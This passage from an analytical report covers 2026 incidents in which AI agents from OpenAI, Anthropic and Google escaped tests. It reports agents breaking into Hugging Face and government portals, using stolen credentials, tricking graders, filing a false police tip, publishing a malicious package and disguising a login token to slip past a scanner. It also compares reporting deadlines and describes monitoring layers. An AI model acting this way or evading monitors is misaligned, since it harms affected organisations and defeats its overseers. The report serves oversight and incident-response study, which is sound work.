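OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it has since tightened its monitoring rules. But recognising those signals sooner might not have been enough. The response of 5 July was serious and included a rebuilt server and new restrictions, yet the agents got around it within days.

Recognition and notification also overlapped on 20 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials before knowing that its own agents were behind the break-in. Hugging Face's reply supplied much of the proof, so the early, incomplete message shortened the investigation.

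### The Australian portal

An experimental OpenAI model, which the company never meant to release, was assigned to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. It got into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This happened at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian Eastern time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. In UTC it was still 18 June, the date in most press accounts.

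OpenAI found the activity while searching old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face case. It made the discovery in mid-August, according to the company statement relayed by IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). According to the Information Age timeline, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September.

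That makes about 54 days for detection and 29 for notification. The dates show no separate recognition delay, because the record of 12 August shows that the security team had by then seen the activity and roughly understood it. If the team first saw the activity some days before writing that record, detection took a little less time.

Accounts that give the delay as a month count from OpenAI's discovery. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days from the access, but it uses UTC for the start date and Australian time for the end date. The gap is 83 days if both dates are in the same time zone. A one-day error hardly matters in a wait that long, but it would matter a great deal under a 24-hour deadline.

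The month is the right figure for judging how OpenAI behaved once it knew, but the agency was exposed for the whole 83 days, because it was running a portal with a serious flaw without knowing it.

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Despite the extra time, the notice was inaccurate. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but in its later statement it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, along with internal files and aggregate statistics. The error mattered because an agency that thinks its passwords and keys are safe has less reason to replace them.

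OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia's security staff first saw it in a daily check 35 and a half hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September. A developer's notification delay does not include the recipient's own recognition delay.

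In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised on 28 September for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. It promised to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour. It later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

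The apology covered activity at four public bodies, and some cases were more serious than others. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and what they downloaded seems to have been public. At Victoria's health department, they used an exposed access key, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information should have been accessible. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model obtained system settings and logs through a public mapping tool. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had accessed anyone's medical records.

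### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. The dates in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) are unusually complete for the period after the search began:

- Thursday 23 July: the review begins. Staff find transcripts in which Claude may have reached the internet, and Anthropic stops all cyber evaluations.
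- Friday 24 July: staff have identified all three incidents.
- Monday 27 July: Anthropic sends notices to the three affected organisations and to Irregular, the partner that built the tests.
- Thursday 30 July: Anthropic publishes its account.

The earliest of these incidents dates from April, so its detection delay was between 84 and 113 days. Recognition then took one day and notification took three days, including a weekend. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

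Anthropic's reviewers knew what to look for from the recent Hugging Face case, a large advantage that OpenAI's staff had lacked in May. This is probably the main reason why recognition took Anthropic a day and OpenAI nearly eight weeks, and it is a good reason to tell other developers about new kinds of failure early.

In one of the three incidents, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already installed and run it. Anthropic learned of this from the July review. As with the spam filter in Philadelphia, an outsider's automatic defence dealt with the immediate problem without anyone finding out where it came from.

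Anthropic said that its wish to disclose the incidents promptly had limited its early analysis. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, on the grounds that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In a longer assessment published in September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. The company said it should not have made such strong claims in July.

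The quick search had also missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed this in August, while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in those transcripts. The incident happened in January, so it took between six and eight months to detect.

The mistaken interpretation misled readers for some weeks but did little harm to the three organisations, which mainly needed to know that a model had been in their systems. Missing the fourth incident was worse, because it delayed notice to another affected party. Even so, holding back the first three notices until the search was complete would have made three organisations wait for the sake of one. This case and the error in OpenAI's email to Services Australia suggest that waiting improves accuracy less than developers may hope, although two cases are weak evidence.

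### The false tip and the visa forms

Anthropic's July search focused on tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It later extended the search to tests that use real websites on purpose, according to *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT. The Philadelphia tip came from a test on real websites, which helps explain why Anthropic found it so much later than the break-ins.

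Detection took 72 days, ending on 28 September, but sources differ by a day on when Anthropic then told the police. Hindustan Times reported that, according to the police, Anthropic notified them on 7 October and a meeting followed the next day. @IT dates the notification to 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), an Associated Press account in the Los Angeles Times, supports the police, and 8 October may be the date of the meeting. By the police's dates, notification took nine days.

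Detection accounted for almost nine-tenths of the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" that the police complained of. The nine days spent on reporting probably made little difference to them, because the tip was sitting in a spam folder. The reporting delay would have mattered more if a detective had been following up the tip.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, the new federal unit for AI, said that Anthropic contacted it on 9 October about incidents discovered in late September, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions*, the same day. For the tip alone, the notification delay was therefore nine days to the police and eleven to the White House and the public.

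The same disclosure covered 20 visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted through the US State Department's website. The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that all were incomplete and none were considered. They probably came from a test described by Search Engine Journal, in which an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form.

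The Insider gives no date for the applications, so we can't calculate how long Anthropic took to detect them. If Anthropic found them in late September with the other government cases, the White House heard about them within about two and a half weeks. The State Department may have heard sooner.

### The cases compared

Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during tests. Press accounts put the delay at either two or four months because they start counting from different points. Neither figure shows whether Google took too long to look for the intrusions or to report them.

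| Case | Detection | Recognition | Notification of affected party | Event to notice | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from the first forbidden internet access that staff saw (OpenAI) | About 0 days | 55 days | Under 1 day | 55 days | 21 July |
| Hugging Face, from the break-in (OpenAI) | 8 days | 1 day | Under 1 day | 9 days | 21 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | About 54 days | Included in detection | About 29 days | 83 days | By 24 September |
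| Earliest of three break-ins during tests (Anthropic) | 84–113 days | 1 day | 3 days, if it was one of the two organisations reached | 88–117 days | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in, from January (Anthropic) | 6–8 months | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September |
| Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) | 72 days | Included in detection | 9 days | 81 days | 9 October |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | Probably under 3 weeks | Unknown | 9 October |
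| Three companies entered by Gemini (Google) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 2 or 4 months in press accounts | September |

Where the delay can be split into parts, notification was the shortest part, or close to it, in every case except the Medicare portal. Rules that only govern how quickly a developer must report an incident it already understands would therefore have changed little in most of these cases, though they would have made a real difference in Australia.

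Detection took so long because, apparently, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had searched its transcripts for this kind of behaviour before July on anything like the scale of their later searches. Hugging Face's notice and its answers to OpenAI helped OpenAI identify its own agents. OpenAI then searched its old runs and found the Australian cases. OpenAI's public announcement led Anthropic to begin a search two days later, which found the break-ins and, after Anthropic widened it, the false tip.

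As a result, most of the detection delays reflect how long before the search the event occurred. If the April break-in had happened on 22 July, the same review would have found it in a day or two, and Anthropic would have seemed very vigilant. An average of these delays would be a poor guide to how quickly either company would notice the next incident.

### Incidents missing from the sample

The incidents that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing from such a table, so the known detection delays probably understate how long detection takes across all incidents. For example, Anthropic's longest known detection delay was under four months at the end of July, but at least six months a month later, because someone had found an older case. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that an AI expert interviewed by Reuters suspects leading companies have had other incidents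 that remain undetected or undisclosed.

The bias may run in the other direction for notification, because the press can't count cases in which a developer catches an agent within minutes, phones the affected company and settles the matter privately. OpenAI's one-day notice to JFrog is known mainly because OpenAI later had to explain a much larger incident.

Most of the key dates also come from the developers, as the discovery date in Philadelphia did. A company could make its notification delay look shorter by dating its discovery from the end of an internal investigation instead of the beginning. METR and Redwood Research have examined the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face case, but most of the other dates have had no such scrutiny.

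Finally, nearly all of these cases came from training or testing, where developers can keep and search the transcripts. We can learn little from them about agents that customers run on their own systems, where the developer may have no transcripts. And a developer that never searched its old transcripts could have had just as many incidents without appearing in the table.

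## How soon a report should be due

A reporting deadline consists of a length, such as 72 hours, and an event that starts the count. The starting event can matter more than the length, because months may pass between an agent's action and its developer's conclusion that the action was reportable. A rule could count from any of these:

- occurrence, when the agent acts
- discovery or awareness, when someone at the company learns of the event
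- reasonable belief, when the company knows enough that a reasonable person would think a reportable event had happened, even if nobody has confirmed it
- determination, when the company concludes that the event qualifies

Take the intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. No 72-hour rule covered it, but if one had, OpenAI's email of 10 September 2026 could have been months late or on time:

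| Starting event | Date | 72 hours end | The email of 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: the model gets into the portal | 19 June | 22 June | 80 days late |
| Awareness: the security team has documented the activity | 12 August | 15 August | 26 days late |
| Determination: OpenAI finishes its investigation | About 10 September | About 13 September | On time |

None of the AI rules discussed below starts the reporting deadline when the incident occurs. That is fair, since a company can't report something it hasn't noticed, but the deadline never starts for a developer that never looks through its transcripts. Regulators can reduce this problem by making companies state when the incident began, so that readers can work out how long detection took. California and the EU's Code of Practice both call for this date.

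A company can influence its own deadline if the count starts when the company decides that an incident is reportable. Public companies in the US must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, as CNA explained in September. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which made the rule, also requires companies to decide this without unreasonable delay, but a company and the SEC may disagree about what is unreasonable.

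New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI models, deals with this better. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The second test depends on what the developer knew, so the developer can't gain time by delaying its determination.

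Any rule based on knowledge must also specify whose knowledge counts. In the Hugging Face case, on-call staff knew about the agents' message board more than a week before the leaders of the incident response did. If only the leaders' knowledge counts, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report than a well-run one. It would be better to count from when the staff who assess alerts have the relevant facts.

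### Current and coming limits

The main AI rules differ in all of these respects.

| Rule | Count starts | Limit | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law. Then updates at least every 4 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Published July 2025 |
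| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Provider, or in some cases deployer, becomes aware of the serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority; AI Office for some providers | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |
| California, SB 53 | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | January 2026 |
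| New York, RAISE Act (Illinois's SB 315 also sets 72 hours) | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | Start of 2027 |

The deadlines in the first row come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI. The AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", so those that have not signed the Code have no fixed deadline. Even signatories may miss the deadlines in "exceptional circumstances".

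The Code allows ten days to report a death but only five to report a break-in. This is probably because a break-in can spread while the authorities are unaware of it, whereas establishing that a model contributed to someone's death often takes time.

The Code's deadline runs from when a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, which can be later than when it learns of the incident. Hugging Face made its break-in public on 16 July, but OpenAI connected it with its own agents only on 20 July, so the five days would have ended on 25 July. This seems reasonable, although it gives a developer some reason not to check whether its model was involved in a break-in reported in the news. The Code weakens this incentive by requiring signatories to report once they suspect their model's involvement "with reasonable likelihood", and to look for signs of incidents in police and media reports,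 social media posts and incident databases.

New York and Illinois allow far less time to report than California does, but the difference would have had little effect in 2026. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the three states' shared definition of a reportable incident, and that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

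### Article 73 after the Digital Omnibus

*Article 73* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems for biometric identification and the administration of justice, as well as safety components of regulated products. The provider must report an incident immediately once it has established a causal link to its system, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and in any event within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads this more leniently, with the deadlines starting only when the provider both knows of a potentially serious incident and sees at least a likely link to its system. A provider that hears of an accident and spends three weeks working out whether its system was involved would miss the 15-day deadline under the first reading, but not under Taylor Wessing's.

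The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, left the text of Article 73 and its start date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. It postponed the sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set out their providers' main duties. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

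Article 73 is therefore in force, but a provider can plausibly argue that no system yet counts as high-risk, so it has nothing to report. The duty may stay narrow after 2027 too. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems placed on the market before December 2027 will face the high-risk requirements only if their providers substantially modify them afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

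The Omnibus did change who receives some reports. If the same company or group makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, the provider generally reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The same applies to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The time limits stay the same, and the AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority in the provider's home country.

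The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission still listed the guidance as in preparation when it proposed the Omnibus, and no final version appears to have been published since.

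The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) excludes the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models, which is the relevant one when a developer's own agents escape from a test. Even a final version would therefore not settle the main question of 2026, which is how soon a developer must report such an escape.

### Comparable rules in cybersecurity

The US has been working on a 72-hour rule for cyber incidents since 2022. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) would require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. MeriTalk (2026) reported that the implementing rule was still under White House review on 11 November 2026. CISA, the agency writing the rule, had faced objections to its scope, cost and overlap with other reporting duties.

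Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a severe security incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission's guidance treats a manufacturer as aware once an initial assessment has given it "a reasonable degree of certainty". That standard allows time for a first look at the evidence but not a complete investigation. It would suit AI incidents well, provided companies had to begin the assessment promptly.

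### Weighing speed against accuracy

The case for waiting is that an alert may be false. A simple calculation shows how much doubt justifies how much delay.

Suppose a monitor raises an alert, and staff estimate a probability p that the event is real. Another D hours of checks would show whether it is. If the event is real, it does h dollars of harm an hour until someone reports it. If it isn't, a report costs c dollars in wasted work and needless shutdowns.

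Reporting now has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, because it costs something only if the alarm is false. Waiting has an expected cost of p × h × D, because it costs something only if the event is real. The developer should report now when waiting costs more, which means when

p / (1 − p) > c / (hD)

The left-hand side is the odds that the event is real. Suppose h is $100,000 an hour, D is 24 hours and c is $50,000. If the event is real, waiting a day costs $2.4 million. The right-hand side is then 50,000 / 2,400,000, or about 0.021, so the threshold for p is about 2%. With these figures, which are invented but not absurd, a developer should report even if it thinks the alarm is very probably false.

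The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions, as changing one at a time shows:

| Change to the example | Report now if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| The checks take 10 minutes | 75% |
| The report would prevent only a tenth of the harm | 17% |
| The checks would expose only half of all false alarms | 1% |
| A false alarm costs $2.4 million | 50% |
| The developer counts only 1% of the harm as its own loss | 68% |

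Staff who can settle the doubt in ten minutes should usually do so before contacting anyone, because the formula supports reporting early only when checking is slow.

A developer can usually stop its own agent without telling anyone, which removes most of the harm with little effort. A report then helps only with the harm that others must prevent, such as misuse of a password that the agent exposed. A report to an authority that can't act on it prevents even less. Reporting earlier still helps when the recipient is slow. If an agency takes a day and a half to open an email whenever it arrives, sending the email a day earlier still ends the harm a day sooner.

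Waiting doesn't always show whether an alarm is false either. If the checks would miss half of all false alarms, the developer would still send many of the same mistaken reports later, so it would gain less by waiting.

The constant rate of harm is perhaps the formula's least realistic assumption. An agent that copies a database does most of its damage in the first few minutes, while one that is spreading through a network does more each hour than the last. Staff may also have little idea of h on the first day. A very low threshold helps, because a developer with a threshold of 2% doesn't need to know whether the chance is 10% or 60%. But the formula is no use to people who don't realise there is anything to estimate, which was roughly OpenAI's problem when its responders found the message board in June.

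The harm from a false alarm depends on who receives it. A mistaken private call to an affected company's security team does little harm, so slight suspicion justifies one. A mistaken public announcement may cost millions, so it should wait for better evidence. The harm also grows with the number of alarms. At the threshold in the example, 48 of every 49 reports would be false, and a recipient who got many such reports would probably stop reading them carefully. A threshold of 2% therefore suits occasional private warnings better than formal reports to a regulator.

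The last row of the table is the best argument for legal deadlines. Other people bear most of the harm when an agent gets into their systems, while the developer bears much of the cost of a false alarm. A developer that counted only its own losses would wait until it was 68% sure, even though society as a whole would be better off if it reported at 2%.

Once staff have confirmed an event, p is close to 1, so the formula gives no reason to wait. This applies to OpenAI's 29-day wait in the Australian case, since the company could have reported the event first and sent the details later.

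### Staged reports

The usual way to get both speed and accuracy is to report in stages. The company sends a short early notice, then fuller reports as it establishes the facts. The Cyber Resilience Act, for example, has three steps. Article 73 allows a provider to submit an incomplete first report if that is necessary to be on time. The Code of Practice requires a first report, regular updates and a final report.

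The first report is much longer under the Code than in California. The Code's version has seven items, including the resulting harm, the chain of events and the evidence of the model's involvement. Signatories provide what they know and record what is missing, and the root cause analysis can wait for a later report. California requires only the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Developers there have 15 days to provide what an informed employee could often write in an hour. Deciding whether the incident qualifies may take longer, but that is a fault in the definition.

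The Code's final report is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved. An incident counts as resolved when the developer has taken corrective measures, so a developer that is slow to fix the problem gets more time for its final report. It still has to send updates every four weeks in the meantime.

Critics of staged reports can object that readers remember the first account of an incident and may never see its errors corrected. Anthropic's July account of its break-ins and OpenAI's first email to Australia both contained errors. But neither company needed to include the mistaken statements in a first notice. Anthropic could have described what its models did without explaining why. OpenAI could have told the agency that it didn't yet know whether the model had obtained credentials, and advised it to replace them as a precaution.

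The report at every stage should therefore separate what staff have observed from what they infer, and carry a label showing whether it is provisional. The Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models seems to lack such a label. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, remarks that one would expect a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

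Legal exposure is a more serious worry for the companies. An early notice shows that the company knew about the event by that date, and it may contain statements that the company later has to retract. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. The Hugging Face case is unlikely to have reassured company lawyers, since according to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation.

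The AI Office was right to want a complete account eventually. But if regulators punish gaps in a first notice, companies will delay reporting until they have filled them. Regulators could avoid this by accepting an honest "not yet known" in the first notice and becoming stricter at each later stage.

The third objection is that reporting takes responders away from containment. The few people who understand an incident on the first day are usually the ones trying to stop it. A large incident might also require separate reports to regulators in the EU, California and New York, with different forms and deadlines. This is a good reason to avoid long forms and duplicate filings, but the objection applies only weakly to a brief notice that someone outside the response team can write.

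Some rules reduce the work of reporting. The Cyber Resilience Act has manufacturers notify the EU's cybersecurity agency and the relevant national response team at the same time, through one platform. The Code lets developers add similar incidents to the report on the first one, as long as they meet the first one's deadlines. By contrast, CISA's general form for cyber incidents has asked for more detail since 9 November, so that the agency can connect related attacks. Detailed answers are useful for that purpose, but most of them could come later.

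### Limits in days and agents that act in minutes

In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to one another and wiped out nearly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) uses the case to argue that interacting AI systems can quickly turn a local failure into a major incident. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists "high velocity" among the features that contribute to a systemic risk, meaning that the risk may materialise faster than anyone can mitigate it, but the Code's shortest reporting limit is two days.

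The incidents of 2026 were slower than the Flash Crash but still too fast for these limits. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Even if OpenAI had learned of the first entry immediately, the Code's five-day deadline would have been 16 July, the day Hugging Face published its own notice. The malicious package that an Anthropic model uploaded to PyPI reached 15 systems in about an hour.

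Shortening the reporting deadlines wouldn't solve this by itself, because the recipients can also take days to act. Article 73 gives a national authority seven days after a notification to take appropriate measures, so an authority that received a report within the hour could still act only after the incident was over.

Interactions between many agents can also make it unclear when the reporting period should start. On the German wiki, the agents' edits built up over about four weeks. Somebody at OpenAI might have seen any one of those edits without having reason to think it was reportable. A rule based on reasonable belief can handle a gradual build-up only if the developer has to consider the edits together rather than as separate events.

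Deadlines measured in days are still useful, because a flaw that an agent has exploited may stay open for weeks and other developers may have the same weakness in their own tests. But reports to authorities mainly help with assigning responsibility and learning. To stop harm, the developer has to halt its agent and warn the affected party directly, and none of the AI rules in the table above sets a time limit for that warning. The Cyber Resilience Act does require manufacturers to inform affected users. CNA notes that all 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, but an agent can do a lot of damage without exposing such data.

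A better system would set a different deadline for each recipient. The affected party should hear within hours of a reasonable suspicion, since a false alarm made privately does little harm. The authority should get a short notice within one to three days of the developer learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and a full report some weeks later. New York's 72-hour limit would suit the short notice if the state's definition covered more incidents.

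A deadline measured in minutes would be realistic only for warnings that software sends without human approval. Few recipients would keep reading these warnings if the monitor that triggers them were usually wrong.

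## From anomaly to alarm inside the developer

All three alerts that reached OpenAI's staff during the Hugging Face episode came from ordinary system monitoring. The 27 June alert, for example, was for a port sweep, in which a program tries one network connection after another to see which are open. No alert came from reading what the agents wrote, although OpenAI later found that the agents were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to trick the software that graded them.

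OpenAI had monitors that could read such reasoning but was not running them on those evaluations. It had concentrated them on its employees' use of frontier models, especially as coding agents, and on major training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that these settings seemed riskiest because they could combine capable models with tools, sensitive systems and network access. By that reasoning, OpenAI should also have monitored tests of hacking skills.

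### What a developer can watch

| Signal | What it can show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internal activity | Patterns that tend to accompany misbehaviour | Detectors that run while the model produces text |
| Written reasoning | What the model seems to be trying to do | Plans to trick an automated grader |
| Tool calls | What the agent actually did | A command that uses someone else's password |
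| Host (the computer the agent runs on) | New accounts, or a program gaining extra privileges | The administrator accounts that agents created on OpenAI's package server |
| Network | Scans, unusual destinations, large transfers | The port sweep of 27 June |

OpenAI is also adding tripwires based on deception. A typical tripwire is a fake password that no legitimate task requires, so any attempt to use it is suspicious.

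These signals work best together. A network log can show that an agent scanned a machine but not why, which the agent's reasoning may explain. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour. A model's written reasoning is also not always an accurate guide to its goals.

A monitor that judges each action separately is easy to get around. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them while its program was running, so the whole token never appeared in one place. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a monitor would have needed to examine the sequence to detect the evasion.

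### How a monitor scores a run

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes two common kinds of monitor. One is a language model with instructions in plain words, such as "check whether this agent exceeded its permissions", and its written answer is the signal. The other is a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers inside the monitored model as its input. A probe of this kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

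p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here a is the list of internal numbers, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The developer chooses a threshold, and the probe flags anything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold flags more real cases but also more innocent ones.

OpenAI uses both kinds in the four layers it describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Some of the details below come from NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

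1. Probes screen the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little, and it also passes on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls. The most advanced training runs and all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and start here.
3. An investigative agent reads the available transcripts, looks up what the evaluation was for and can run code to examine evidence. OpenAI has separate investigators for security cases that may need intervention and for behaviour that is worth studying.
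4. In sensitive work, a further automated check compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The 5% sample is much better at finding repeated behaviour than single events. If the probes miss a behaviour that occurs in one run, the reviewer still has a 5% chance of seeing it. If they miss it in 45 runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%.

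The system then has to rank what it finds. A likely breach of a critical security boundary gets the highest priority, while lesser concerns produce an ordinary notification. Ranking by outcome can be misleading. When OpenAI tested an earlier monitor on the long-running model, one of the cases it missed was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, and OpenAI classed the case as low-severity. That rating may be fair, since the damage would have been confined to one machine, but the timeout was luck and shouldn't lower the rank.

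Minor flags are also worth counting. OpenAI tracks them during a training run and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause the run. OpenAI later reviewed transcripts from the run that helped produce the main Hugging Face model and found that the rate of serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during the run. A count kept at the time might have revealed the trend even if no single message had seemed alarming.

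### The rules of August 2026

On 18 August OpenAI announced new rules for responding to alerts:

- OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface concerning activity.
- The gravest alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour, and OpenAI lets the people it pages end the experiment.
- If they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

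OpenAI applied this monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a stronger model, it covered every use that involved tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. By November OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that involved tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

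In June the on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the pause rule, they would now need good evidence that it was safe to continue.

The 30-minute goal starts when a monitor flags the activity, which can be some time after the agent acts. For major training runs and Codex, the reviewer model checks at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Even then, an agent could act for up to 90 minutes before a pause, with 30 minutes until the check, 30 until the notification and 30 while staff decide. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents took 86 minutes to go from building a malicious data file to obtaining secrets from one of Hugging Face's production servers. There were plenty of earlier signs in that case, but another attack might give less warning.

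OpenAI has since made stopping faster. Its "Control Room" can halt further model output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the systems that run the models, so research teams don't each need their own off switch. For critical threats, the monitoring system can stop the affected work before anyone investigates, according to РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*. Stopping first makes sense when an agent seems to be outside its sandbox (its sealed test environment), because the 30 minutes of human judgement are then the most dangerous part of the delay.

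### Would the new system have caught the Hugging Face attack?

In its August report, OpenAI said its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It later replayed the recorded activity with the monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

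OpenAI had already studied the attack when it ran the replay, so it knew what the monitors had to find. A new kind of attack would be harder to detect.

The 30-hour figure is also puzzling. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the public internet at 00:06 on 8 July and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, more than 76 hours later. An alert half an hour after that first access would have come about three days before the breach. Thirty hours fits better with the night of 9 July, when an agent that had taken control of its host machine got past the network controls. OpenAI may count that as the escape. But if the replay included 8 July, the monitors apparently did not trigger a page for the earlier access.

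The alert of 27 June did not stop the attack, and a page might not have either. The pause rule is meant to prevent a repeat, but replaying agents' behaviour can't test what people would do.

The claim is still plausible, because the main gap in July was that no misalignment monitor was running on the hacking tests. Even a mediocre monitor would have been an improvement, especially against agents that wrote down what they were doing.

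A live case on 20 September is better evidence. An OpenAI model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, to get limited internet access. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, so staff could investigate while the run was still going. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. One success doesn't establish a detection rate. METR and Redwood Research also found several vulnerabilities in three weeks of testing OpenAI's safeguards, РБК-Украина reported.

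### Ten real alerts among ten thousand

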